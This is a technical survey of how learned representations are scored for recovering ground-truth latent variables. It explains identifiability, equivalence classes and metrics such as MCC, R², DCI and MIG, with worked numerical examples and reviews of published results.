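# Measuring whether learned representations recover ground-truth latent variables: permutation error, intervention scores and their limits

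## What has to be recovered, and up to what changes

Representation learning uses machine learning to turn bulky data, such as the pixels of an image or the readings of many sensors, into a short list of numbers. Some researchers only want numbers that help with a later task, such as sorting images into classes. Others want the numbers to match the quantities that produced the data, so that one number follows the position of an object and another follows its hue. Evaluators can score a model on this if they know the true quantities.

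*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026), a study of how the usual scores fail, starts with d unobserved latent variables z = (z1, …, zd), drawn by nature or a simulator. An unknown function g turns them into an observation, x = g(z). The model's encoder f then computes m learned variables from the observation, ẑ = f(x). A score is a single number computed from many pairs of z and ẑ. Because z is unknown for an ordinary photograph, evaluators mostly use synthetic data. For example, a program draws a position and a hue, renders an object with them, and stores both values with the image.

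### Why exact recovery is too much to ask

No method can guarantee that ẑ equals z from x alone, because x does not determine every property of z. Take images of a ball with horizontal position z1 and brightness z2. Define two new variables, z1′ = −3·z2 and z2′ = z1/2, and a new generating function that undoes this change before applying the old one: g′(z1′, z2′) = g(2·z2′, −z1′/3). Both descriptions yield the same images with the same frequencies. They differ in the order of the variables, the sign of brightness and the units, but an encoder trained on the images has no basis for choosing between them. In *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) make the more general point that the order of unobserved variables is arbitrary, and so is their scale in a very wide sense, since the generating function can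 absorb any invertible change of each variable.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if two different settings of its parameters never produce the same distribution of observations. Their example of a model that is not identifiable is a simulated coin. The program draws z from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and shows heads whenever z is above zero. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives about 69% heads, and so does a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 4, so no number of tosses can distinguish the two settings. Identifiability depends on the model and its assumptions, so a better training algorithm cannot make a model identifiable.

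Losing order, sign and scale does little harm. Rotation does more, because it mixes the variables. If z1 and z2 are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, a scatterplot of them is a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. The variables (z1 + z2)/√2 and (z1 − z2)/√2 are then also independent Gaussians with variance 1, and they fit the data exactly as well, but each mixes position with brightness. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, a survey by Moran and Aragam (2026), traces this difficulty to classical factor analysis, where infinitely many solutions fit the data equally well.

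### The three usual equivalence classes

A theorem about recovery therefore has to specify how much it leaves undetermined. It does this by naming an equivalence class, the set of changes to the latent variables that are treated as harmless. Under Joshi and colleagues' definition, the encoder f identifies the latent variables z up to a class if the overall map h, given by ẑ = f(g(z)) = h(z), belongs to that class. Three classes are common, all stated for equal numbers of learned and latent variables (m = d).

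The strictest criterion allows the learned variables to differ from the true ones only by permutation and rescaling. For example, with two true variables z1 and z2, the learned variables ẑ1 = −3·z2 and ẑ2 = 0.5·z1 meet this criterion. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) describes permutation and rescaling as the common ambiguities of linear latent variable models.

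A looser class allows permutation and any smooth invertible change of each variable separately, for instance ẑ1 = exp(z2) and ẑ2 = tanh(z1). Each learned variable still depends on only one latent variable, but it can stretch or compress that variable's scale, so equal steps in brightness no longer give equal steps in ẑ1.

The remaining class allows any invertible linear map, usually with a constant added (an "affine" map). Here the variables may blend. An instance worth keeping at hand is the *mixed code*:

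ẑ1 = 2·z1 + z2
ẑ2 = z1 + 2·z2

The mixed code loses no information, since z1 = (2·ẑ1 − ẑ2)/3 and z2 = (2·ẑ2 − ẑ1)/3. For example, a ball with z = (1, 0) gets the code (2, 1), and the two formulas return 1 and 0. But each learned variable mixes position and brightness, so changing the brightness alone changes both. Such a representation is called *entangled*.

Both looser classes include permutation and rescaling, but neither class contains the other, because the mixed code does not change each variable separately and an exponential is not linear. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026), which compares independent retrainings of the same model, also uses another class, rigid transformations such as rotations.

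Every score tests recovery up to a particular class of changes. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent variable with one learned variable and averages the absolute correlations, so it allows for permutation and rescaling, or for separate changes to each variable if it uses rank correlations. R² from a linear regression on all the learned variables allows for any invertible linear map, and Joshi and colleagues note that it cannot distinguish such a map from a reordering. On the mixed code this R² is 1. If the theorem under test guarantees recovery up to an invertible linear map, 1 is the correct result, and an MCC below 1 is not evidence against the theorem. If the theorem guarantees recovery of the separate variables, an R² of 1 does not confirm it. A score is meaningful only for the class it targets, so readers cannot interpret a reported 0.95 unless the paper names that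 class.

### Where the scores are in use

Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the latent variables are statistically independent and tries to unmix them, for example in recordings of brain activity. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka (2023), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis for principled disentanglement in unsupervised deep learning*, review the classical result for linear mixing: if at most one source is Gaussian, independence fixes the sources up to order, scale and sign. Independence is not enough for nonlinear mixing, as they show with a construction that goes back to Darmois in the 1950s. The construction replaces the first observed variable by its percentile, the second by its percentile among the cases with the same first value, and so on. The resulting variables are independent whatever the data were, and the first depends only on the first observed variable,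 so the first pixel of an image would count as a true source. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) likewise states that there are infinitely many independent solutions without further structure. Recovering the sources therefore requires extra information, such as the order of events in time or an auxiliary label that shifts the distributions of the sources. For example, time-contrastive learning cuts a recording into segments and trains a network to classify each data point by its segment, which the network can only do well by tracking how the sources change.

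Causal representation learning drops the assumption of independence, because its latent variables may cause one another. In one of Moran and Aragam's examples, the observations are the expression levels of many genes, the latent variables are biological processes, and the experimenters disable chosen genes. Data from such experiments replace the independence assumption that ICA uses to recover the latent variables. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that for two latent variables, ordinary data plus one "perfect" intervention on each suffice for recovery up to order and an invertible change of each variable, except in finely tuned cases. A perfect intervention removes all influence of the variable's causes. For more than two variables, their proof uses two distinct interventions on each.

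In deep learning, the same goal is called disentanglement, a looser term that Hyvärinen and colleagues criticize as vague. A typical method trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few random variables and reconstructs the data from them, and adds a penalty that pushes those variables towards independence. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) relates this work to nonlinear ICA, where the sources are generally not identifiable. The problem is, if anything, worse for the standard variational autoencoder, because it assumes the variables follow a round Gaussian distribution, which rotation leaves unchanged. Disentanglement also doesn't depend on whether people have names for the factors, as *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* observes.

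Concept bottleneck models use concepts that people have named in advance. In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues trained networks to predict human-labelled concepts first and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. One network graded arthritis in knee x-rays from ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Another sorted photographs of birds into 200 species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Because the answer depends only on the predicted concepts, a user can change it by correcting one of them, in what is called a *concept intervention*. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can correct that value, and the network recomputes the grade. When only two predicted concepts were replaced with their true values, the root mean square error of the x-ray grade, which runs from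 0 to 3, fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

The benefit depends on recovery, though. In a version trained with little weight on the concepts, the learned concepts matched the true ones less closely, and inserting the true values, as a user correcting the model's mistakes would do, made the grades slightly less accurate.

### R² and AUC

R², one of two basic quantities that recur inside the more elaborate scores, is for latent variables that take continuous values. To compute it, one predicts the latent variable from the learned ones, divides the sum of squared errors by the sum that results from always guessing the mean, and subtracts the result from 1. Perfect prediction gives 1, and guessing the mean gives 0. In the mixed code, ẑ1 weights z1 by 2 and z2 by 1. If z1 and z2 are independent with equal variance, they contribute to the variance of ẑ1 in a ratio of four to one, so ẑ1 alone has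 an R² of 0.8 for z1 and 0.2 for z2. ẑ1 and ẑ2 together give an R² of 1 for both latent variables.

R² can fall below 0 on fresh data. In *Sample-Efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025) fitted linear maps from one model's learned variables to the true variables behind a set of rendered images. The average R² was −0.35 with 10 labelled examples and 0.44 with 10,000. The representation was the same in both cases and only the regression improved, so a low R² may reflect the evaluator's sample rather than the encoder.

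AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is used for concepts that are either present or absent. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen case with the concept gets a higher predicted value than a randomly chosen case without it. Suppose two x-rays with a bone spur get predicted values of 0.9 and 0.4, and three without one get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The x-ray with the spur gets the higher value in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0.5 means it is no better than chance.

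### Intervening and conditioning

Conditioning on a variable's value selects the cases where it has that value, whereas intervening sets the variable from outside. Moran and Aragam explain that an intervention cuts the variable off from its usual causes and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. Fokkema and colleagues mention a model trained on photographs from Switzerland, where cows and mountains often appear together. Selecting the photographs with a cow also selects most of the mountains, but adding a cow to a scene does not make a mountain appear.

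A numerical example shows the difference between conditioning and intervening. Suppose z1 and z2 are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and a common cause gives them a correlation of 0.5. A perfect encoder returns ẑ = z. Among cases with z1 = 1, the average of ẑ2 is 0.5, so the encoder appears to mix position into brightness. If z1 is instead set to 1 by intervention, the average of ẑ2 correctly stays at 0. For the mixed code, conditioning on z1 = 1 gives averages of 2.5 and 2, while intervening gives 2 and 1, the actual weights of z1 in the code.

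An evaluator can intervene on a latent variable, by rendering the image again with a new position, or on a learned variable, by overwriting ẑ1 and recomputing the model's output. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark study of concept bottleneck models, likewise lists correcting a predicted concept separately from editing the raw input to toggle it. Koh and colleagues say explicitly that their interventions act on the model. They give the example of swelling, which may be a good sign of arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can improve the grade it predicts, although making a knee swell would not give the patient arthritis.

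### Which way is good

Two of the scores, permutation error and the oracle impurity score (OIS), are better when low. Permutation error is the share of latent variables that a method matches to the wrong learned variable, so two wrong matches out of ten give 0.2. OIS measures how much the learned concepts differ from the true labels in how well they predict all the concepts. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) introduced OIS together with the niche impurity score (NIS), which measures how well a concept can be predicted from learned concepts that seem unrelated to it.

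| Score | Best value | What a bad value looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation error | 0 | towards 1 |
| OIS | 0 | towards 1 |
| MCC | 1 | towards 0 |
| R² | 1 | 0 or below |
| DCI disentanglement (how far each learned variable serves to predict only one latent variable) | 1 | towards 0 |
| NIS | about 0.5 | towards 1 |

NIS is easy to misread because lower scores are better. It averages AUCs, so its best value is chance level. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) interprets it the same way, with 0.5 meaning no impurity and 1 meaning that concept information is dispersed over many learned concepts. Sorting a results table from high to low would therefore rank a model with a NIS of 0.9 above a less impure one with 0.55.

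## Measuring how good the match is: correlation, regression and importance scores

MCC, R² and DCI disentanglement each measure a different property of a code. MCC measures whether each latent variable closely matches a learned one. R² measures whether the learned variables together contain the information in the latent variables, and DCI disentanglement measures whether each learned variable helps predict only one latent variable. The three scores can therefore differ without any being wrong. For the mixed code, with independent latent variables of variance 1, they are 0.894, 1 and 0.08, respectively.

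### MCC: a good partner for each latent variable

To compute the MCC, an evaluator takes the absolute correlation between every latent variable and every learned variable, then picks the one-to-one pairing with the highest total (an assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly). The average over the chosen pairs is the score. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) writes it as

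MCC = max over π of (1/d) · Σⱼ |corr(zⱼ, ẑ_π(j))|

where π runs over all orderings of the d learned variables. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) traces its use as a recovery score to Hyvärinen and Morioka's work of 2016.

In the mixed code, ẑ1 = 2·z1 + z2 has variance 4 + 1 = 5 and covariance 2 with z1, so their correlation is 2/√5, or 0.894. The correlation between ẑ1 and z2 is 1/√5, or 0.447. By symmetry, pairing ẑ1 with z1 and ẑ2 with z2 gives an average of 0.894, and the opposite pairing gives 0.447. The MCC uses the higher average, so it is 0.894.

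That score looks closer to perfect than it is, because the MCC often cannot reach the lower part of its scale. For example, if the learned variables are a rotation of two independent latent variables with equal variance, the MCC is always at least 1/√2, or about 0.707. It reaches this minimum at a rotation of 45 degrees, where each learned variable mixes the two latent variables equally.

The usual (Pearson) correlation measures how well a straight line fits, so the Pearson MCC tests for recovery up to permutation and rescaling. Spearman correlation compares ranks, which any increasing function leaves unchanged, so the Spearman MCC is still 1 when the encoder also stretches or compresses each variable separately. For example, if the latent variables are Gaussian and ẑ1 = exp(z1) and ẑ2 = exp(z2), the Spearman MCC is 1 but the Pearson MCC is 1/√(e − 1), about 0.76. The mixed code therefore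 has a higher Pearson MCC than this code, which separates the variables completely. The mixed code scores about the same on both versions, with a Spearman MCC of 0.886 for Gaussian latent variables.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues found the Pearson and Spearman versions of the MCC almost identical in their experiments, and they call the MCC a proxy for recovery up to permutation and invertible changes of each variable. Computing both takes little extra work, and if Spearman is much higher, the encoder has probably distorted the variables' scales nonlinearly.

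### R²: is the information there at all?

R² measures recovery through a regression that predicts each latent variable from all the learned variables at once. The evaluator fits the regression on part of the data (Joshi and colleagues use 80%), computes R² for each latent variable on the rest, and averages the results. A linear regression measures recovery up to an invertible linear map, so the mixed code gets the full score of 1.

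MCC averages correlations, whereas R² works with squares, so the two are easy to misread side by side. If each learned variable is its latent variable plus some noise, with a correlation of 0.9, the MCC is 0.9 and R² is 0.81, even though the encoder hasn't mixed the latent variables. Squaring the correlations before averaging them makes the comparison fair. In the mixed code, ẑ1 has a correlation of 0.894 with z1, so it alone explains 0.894² ≈ 0.8 of the variance in z1. The regression explains the remaining 0.2 by using ẑ2 to remove z2's contribution to ẑ1.

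A nonlinear regression, such as a neural network or a set of decision trees, allows more kinds of change to the code without lowering the score. For the exponential code above, the linear R² is 1/(e − 1), about 0.58, and a flexible enough regression raises it to 1. But if the latent variables can be worked out from the image at all, a sufficiently powerful regression can work them out from the raw pixels, so an "encoder" that returns the image unchanged would get a perfect nonlinear R². A high nonlinear R² therefore shows that the encoder kept the information, but not how the encoder arranged it.

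### DCI: one use for each learned variable

Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed the DCI scores (disentanglement, completeness, informativeness). *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) restates them and works out how they relate to identifiability. As before, a regression predicts each latent variable from the learned ones, but the evaluator also records how much each learned variable contributed. Let Wᵢⱼ be the importance of ẑᵢ for predicting zⱼ, scaled so that the importances for each latent variable add up to 1.

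Disentanglement looks at one learned variable at a time. Divide its importances by their sum to get shares Pᵢⱼ, and compute

Dᵢ = 1 − H(Pᵢ), where H(Pᵢ) = −Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ · log Pᵢⱼ, with logarithms to base d.

H, the entropy of the shares, is 0 if one latent variable has the whole share and 1 if all d have equal shares. The overall score D is the average of the Dᵢ, weighted by each learned variable's total importance.

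Completeness (C) uses the same entropy in the other direction, over the learned variables that contribute to one latent variable, with logarithms to base m. C is 1 if each latent variable needs only one learned variable. Informativeness is 1 minus the prediction error. It equals R² if the error is squared error and the latent variables have variance 1.

For the mixed code, the regression returns z1 = (2·ẑ1 − ẑ2)/3 and z2 = (2·ẑ2 − ẑ1)/3. Taking absolute coefficients as importances, ẑ1 has importance 2/3 for z1 and 1/3 for z2. The entropy is (2/3)·log₂(3/2) + (1/3)·log₂ 3 = 0.918, so D1 = 0.082, and ẑ2 gets the same by symmetry. Hence D = C = 0.08 and I = 1. (In general one has to standardize the learned variables first, since coefficients depend on units. Here ẑ1 and ẑ2 have equal variance anyway.)

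The class that DCI targets depends on the regression. Eastwood and colleagues prove that if m = d and D, C and I are all 1, the representation recovers the true variables up to order and sign when the regression is linear and all variables have variance 1. With a nonlinear regression, the same scores and m = d imply recovery up to order and an invertible change of each variable, provided that the regression is invertible and smooth and that an importance is zero only if the regression ignores that variable.

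The last row of this table shows that all three parts are needed. The values are for independent Gaussian latent variables with unlimited data, and the importances are the absolute coefficients of a linear regression on standardized variables.

| Code | MCC (Pearson) | MCC (Spearman) | Linear R² | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ẑ1 = −3·z2, ẑ2 = 0.5·z1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ẑ1 = exp(z1), ẑ2 = exp(z2) | 0.76 | 1 | 0.58 | 1 |
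| Mixed code | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | 0.71 | 0.69 | 1 | 0 |
| Each zⱼ plus noise of variance 99 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 |

The noisy code is nearly useless, but its disentanglement is perfect because the little information each learned variable contains is about only one latent variable. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of such metrics, also found in an experiment that disentanglement and completeness (which it calls modularity and compactness) can be high when hardly any information is recoverable. If a paper reports D without I, readers can't tell whether its code has this problem.

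### Choices that change the score but not the representation

D depends heavily on how one defines importance. Squaring the coefficients of the mixed code, instead of taking absolute values, changes the shares from 2/3 and 1/3 to 0.8 and 0.2 and raises D from 0.08 to 0.28. Splitting R² between the learned variables by their Shapley values (each variable's average contribution over all orders of adding them) also gives 0.8 and 0.2.

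The Lasso, one of the two regressions that Eastwood and Williams used, penalizes the size of the coefficients and so tends to set small ones to exactly zero. If we standardize the mixed code and minimize half the mean squared error plus 0.15 times the sum of absolute coefficients, the Lasso drops ẑ2 from the prediction of z1, and ẑ1 from the prediction of z2. Each learned variable then helps predict only one latent variable, so D and C rise to 1 although the code is as mixed as before, while informativeness falls from 1 to 0.78.

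Papers vary a good deal in how they fit the regression and measure importance. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* fits gradient boosted trees, an ensemble of small decision trees, with 10,000 training and 5,000 test points. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) measures importance by how much each learned variable reduces the model's training criterion. *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) reports that a choice in the regression step strongly affected its DCI scores. Disentanglement values from papers that use different regressions are therefore not comparable, even on the same dataset.

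The entropy formula itself is disputed. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) argues that a learned variable should score high if it reflects one latent variable well and all the others equally poorly, and gives an example where DCI assigns such a variable only 0.6. Suppose there are ten latent variables and a learned variable has a share of 0.73 for one of them. Its disentanglement is 0.49 if the remaining 0.27 is spread evenly over the other nine, and 0.75 if it all goes to one of them. The formula therefore favours the second case, although someone who wants to adjust one factor without disturbing another may well prefer nine weak side effects to one strong one.

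Held-out data matters whenever the evaluator fits something. When a linear regression on 50 pure-noise learned variables is fitted to 101 examples, R² averages 0.5 on those examples but is 0 or below on new ones. MCC involves less fitting, since only the pairing and the signs are fitted, but von Kügelgen and colleagues still compute it on held-out data.

Averages can also hide the complete loss of a variable. An encoder that recovers nine of ten latent variables perfectly and the tenth not at all gets an MCC of 0.9, the same as an encoder whose ten correlations are all 0.9. The difference matters if the lost variable is, for example, the presence of a pedestrian.

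R² can also hide the loss of a low-variance latent variable, because some evaluators add up the mean squared errors of all the variables and divide by the total variance, instead of averaging the separate R² values. Suppose position has variance 100 and brightness has variance 1, and the encoder recovers position perfectly but loses brightness entirely. The average R² is 0.5, but the pooled R² is 1 − 1/101, or about 0.99.

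The version of D in *A Sober Look* stays at 1 when no learned variable has any importance for the lost one, because it weights the learned variables by their share of the total importance. *Unsupervised Disentanglement with Tensor Product Representations on the Torus* (2022) corrects for this by multiplying D by the rank of the importance matrix divided by d, which here gives 0.9. The corrected score still doesn't identify the missing variable. Printing the full table of correlations or importances does, and for ten variables it takes little space.

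### Size and ease of use

DCI-ES, an extension by Eastwood and colleagues, adds two scores. They start from the problem with nonlinear regression described above, that informativeness measures how much a regression can extract, regardless of the effort required. They compare a noisy copy of the latent variables, the raw image, and a linear mixture of the latent variables. A linear regression does well on the noisy copy but cannot remove the noise. It does badly on the raw image, but a sufficiently powerful regression does better on the raw image than on the noisy copy. A linear regression recovers the latent variables perfectly from the linear mixture, yet D = 0 if the mixture is even.

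*Explicitness* (E) measures this ease of use. The evaluator trains regressions of increasing capacity, for example trees of increasing depth, and plots test error against capacity. E is 1 minus the ratio of two areas. The first is the area between this curve and a horizontal line at its lowest point. The second is the area of the triangle formed by a straight-line drop from a baseline error to the best possible error. Suppose capacities 1, 2 and 3 give errors of 0.5, 0.1 and 0, the baseline error is 1 and the best possible error is 0. The area under the curve is 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.35, the triangle's area is 1, and E = 1 − 0.35/1 = 0.65. If the simplest regression already attains the lowest error, E is 1. The noisy copy can also score 1, so E should be reported with I too.

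*Size* (S) is d/m, the number of latent variables divided by the number of learned ones. It is included because larger representations tend to do better on the other scores. In autoencoders trained on images with seven known factors, informativeness rose from 0.92 to 1.0 and explicitness from 0.71 to 0.93 as the number of learned variables grew from 7 to 500, while S fell from 1 to 0.01.

When the simplest regression model used is linear, the scores together indicate the equivalence class. If D, C, I and E are all 1, the encoder has recovered the variables up to order and sign. If only E is below 1, it has recovered them up to a separate invertible transformation of each variable. If I and E are 1 but D and C are not, it has recovered them up to an invertible linear map. The mixed code, with I = E = S = 1 and D = C = 0.08, is an example of this linear case.

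This diagnosis also depends on the condition on importances. Eastwood and colleagues use SAGE, which computes Shapley values for any regression, but they warn that it may violate the condition. A variable that sometimes helps a prediction and sometimes harms it can have an average contribution of zero even though the regression uses it.

### Mutual information

Other scores replace the regression with mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024) prefers mutual information because it avoids possible biases from a predictor's weights and accuracy.

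The *mutual information gap* (MIG) is the difference between the highest and second-highest mutual information that the learned variables have with a latent variable, divided by that latent variable's entropy and averaged over all latent variables. In the mixed code with Gaussian latent variables, z1 shares 1.16 bits with ẑ1 and 0.16 bits with ẑ2, a gap of exactly 1 bit. To get a usable entropy for a continuous variable, the evaluator has to sort its values into bins. With 16 equally filled bins, the entropy is 4 bits and the MIG is about 0.2, and with finer bins the MIG drops towards 0.

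*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) points out that MIG measures only completeness. Let z1 and z2 be independent coin flips with values 0 and 1, and let ẑ1 = 2·z1 + z2 while ẑ2 is constant. Then ẑ1 determines both flips and ẑ2 carries no information about either, so the MIG is 1 even though the two flips are encoded in the same learned variable.

The same paper proposed *InfoMEC*, which scores modularity, explicitness and compactness separately. Modularity (InfoM) is the average share of each learned variable's mutual information that belongs to its top latent variable, rescaled so that an even spread gives 0. In the mixed code the share is 1.16/1.32, or 0.88, and InfoM is about 0.76, while DCI disentanglement, which measures the same property, is 0.08. Compactness is calculated the same way, with the roles of learned and latent variables swapped. Explicitness is the share of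 a latent variable's uncertainty that a predictor from a chosen class, such as linear predictors, can remove, so it plays the role of R².

A representation with more active learned variables than latent ones cannot be both perfectly modular and perfectly compact, and *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* gives priority to modularity. It also notes that mutual information is simple to estimate only if both variables are discrete. Its own method makes the learned variables discrete, but with most other encoders the evaluator has to choose bins instead of a regression.

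### What papers report

Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 papers on causal representation learning and nonlinear ICA, published from 2020 to 2025 at major machine learning venues. Of these, 25 relied on MCC, 9 on R² and 2 on DCI. None used MIG, and several used no standard score, relying instead on the training objective or visual inspection. MCC was more common in nonlinear ICA (61% of papers) than in causal representation learning (29%). MCC, the most popular score, measures recovery of the separate variables, but many theorems guarantee only a weaker form of recovery.

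How much that matters depends on the use. *ICE-BeeM* (Khemakhem, Monti and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes weak identifiability, up to a linear map, from strong identifiability, up to order, scale and a constant shift. Weak identifiability may be enough for a classifier trained on the learned variables, because the classifier can compensate for the linear map. But a method that looks for causes by testing whether learned variables are independent of observed ones would fail, because a rotation, which is a linear map, changes which pairs are independent.

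Some recent papers choose the score to fit the guarantee. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, study noise that depends on the latent variables. When the disturbance is small and each latent variable affects the observations in a distinct way, they prove that the separate variables can be recovered, and they report MCC. When the disturbance may be larger, they only bound how far the learned variables are from some invertible transformation of all the true variables together, and they report R² after aligning the learned variables with the true ones. Their method outperforms the alternatives on both scores, but the two experiments use different synthetic datasets, so the R² result is no evidence that the method also recovers the separate variables when the disturbance may be larger.

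In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) computed both linear R² and MCC on the same encoders. They studied contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give similar codes to related observations, such as two crops of one photograph, and different codes to unrelated observations. The latent variables were the three coordinates of a random point on a sphere. Their theorem guarantees recovery up to a rotation or reflection if the related pairs vary in every direction. Across five ways of generating the observations, linear R² ranged from 0.99 to 1.00 and MCC from 0.775 to 0.858.

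The method did what the theorem guarantees, though a reader who saw only the MCC might conclude that it half worked. The training objective doesn't favour one rotation over another, so the MCC mostly reflects which rotation a training run happened to end in. For example, a reflection of the three coordinates whose matrix has entries of size 1/3 and 2/3 would give an MCC of 0.667 without losing any information. Zaliaduonis and colleagues also compared the inner products between pairs of points before and after encoding. These differed by 0.031 or less on average, so the encoder had kept the shape of the sphere.

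In a further experiment, they held one coordinate fixed within each related pair, which breaks the theorem's condition. When the observations were simply the latent coordinates, the linear R² of an ordinary network fell to 0.06. An encoder designed to invert the generating process restored it to 0.99, with an MCC of 0.80. For observations that twist the sphere around its vertical axis, the designed encoder reached an R² of 1.00 and an MCC of 0.999, probably because its formula has that axis built in and leaves no rotation free. The two designed encoders have nearly the same R², and only the MCC shows that the second recovered the individual coordinates.

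## Checking a score against known sources of error

A surprising score may be due to the encoder, its training or the score itself. To test the score alone, a researcher can compute it on a code written by hand, such as the mixed code, instead of a trained one. The researcher then knows exactly how the code depends on the latent variables, so any error comes from the score.

In 2019, *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* checked five scores this way, requiring each to be high for every code that has the property in question and low for every code that lacks it. Only MIG met both requirements, and only for completeness. The FactorVAE score, for example, holds one latent variable fixed and finds the learned variable that then varies least. It measures how well a classifier can identify the fixed latent variable from the index of that learned variable. A code made of three blends of three latent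 variables, one of them ẑ1 = 0.5·z1 + 0.4·z2 + 0.5·z3, got a perfect 1, because fixing a given latent variable always reduced the variance of one particular blend slightly more than that of the others. DCI disentanglement was 0.957 for a code whose second learned variable was nearly useless, because the score gives such a variable little weight.

Different metrics can also give the same code very different scores. In *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023), one entangled code scored 0.89 on BetaVAE and 0.83 on the related FactorVAE metric, but 0.28 on DCI disentanglement and 0.18 on MIG. *Measuring Disentanglement* criticized an earlier comparison for not explaining why one score sometimes falls when the others rise. Joshi and colleagues try to explain such cases by working out when each metric fails.

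### Structure of the latent variables, geometry of the encoder

Joshi and colleagues independently vary how the latent variables relate to one another and how the code relates to the latent variables. Unless they say otherwise, they use 1,000 samples of five latent variables and average over five random seeds. A false positive is a high score for a code that doesn't recover the latent variables up to the claimed equivalence class, and a false negative is a low score for one that does.

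Their example for the structure of the latent variables is an electric circuit. Four quantities determine what its sensors record: the ambient temperature T, the resistance R, the current I and the voltage V. Two laws connect them:

R = R₀·(1 + α·(T − T₀))
V = I·R

A resistor with R₀ = 100 ohms at T₀ = 20 °C and α = 0.004 per degree has a resistance of 110 ohms at 45 °C, so a current of 0.2 amperes produces a voltage of 22 volts. T and I determine R and V, so the four quantities have only two degrees of freedom. Joshi and colleagues call this number the *effective dimensionality*, which is d minus the number of independent constraints. An encoder can therefore output only T and I without losing information, but if it outputs only T and R, the current can't be recovered.

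Correlation alone doesn't reduce the effective dimensionality. If a thermostat makes T and I rise and fall together, each still varies somewhat on its own, and an encoder that drops either one loses information. The study therefore covers independent latent variables, correlated ones, and two kinds of constraint. In the simpler kind, one variable is a function of one other, as R is of T. In the second kind, one variable is a function of several others, as V is of I and R.

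The test codes include rescaled copies of the latent variables, nonlinear transformations of each variable separately, linear mixtures, codes with too few or too many learned variables, and pure noise. A basic check uses a perfect encoder, which only rescales each latent variable. With this encoder, MCC and R² stayed at about 1 for every latent structure, but DCI disentanglement fell below 1 when z2 was a function of z1, such as z1³.

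That drop comes from the regression. Decision trees only compare values with thresholds, so z1 and z1³ are equally useful to them, and the trees may use either learned variable to predict either latent variable. If they divide the importance evenly, each of the two learned variables has a disentanglement of 0.57 when d = 5, and D is 0.83. When d = 20, D is 0.98, which fits the finding that the drop shrinks with more latent variables.

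A linear regression avoids the problem because ẑ1 already predicts z1 exactly, so the fit gives ẑ2 a coefficient of zero. Joshi and colleagues instead say that z1 and z1³ are uncorrelated for a Gaussian z1, but the correlation between the two is 3/√15, or about 0.77.

### Correlated latent variables

Suppose that z1 and z2 have variance 1 and correlation ρ. In the mixed code, ẑ1 = 2·z1 + z2 then has covariance 2 + ρ with z1 and variance 5 + 4ρ, so

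corr(ẑ1, z1) = (2 + ρ)/√(5 + 4ρ)

By symmetry, this is also the MCC, which rises from 0.894 at ρ = 0 to 0.945 at ρ = 0.5 and 0.989 at ρ = 0.9, even though the encoder is the same in all three cases. If position and brightness nearly always change together, a blend of the two correlates strongly with each, so the MCC is almost as high for the blend as for the variable itself.

Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, claim that a linear mixture of causally related variables would get an MCC of 1. This is slightly too strong, because the MCC of a true mixture only approaches 1 as ρ approaches 1 or −1. The mixed code's MCC is lowest at ρ = −0.5, where it is 0.866, and rises on both sides.

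Joshi and colleagues state that the MCC tends to 1 at both extremes for linearly entangled encoders in general, but their proof covers only symmetric mixtures of the form z1 + ε·z2 and ε·z1 + z2, with ε between 0 and 1. (The mixed code has this form with ε = 1/2, apart from a factor of 2.) The code ẑ1 = z1 + z2 and ẑ2 = z1 − z2 is also linear and invertible, but its MCC behaves differently. The difference z1 − z2 has an absolute correlation of √((1 − ρ)/2) with each latent, which falls from 0.707 at ρ = 0 to 0.224 at ρ = 0.9. Over the same range, the MCC falls from 0.707 to 0.60, and it tends to 0.5 rather than 1 as ρ approaches 1.

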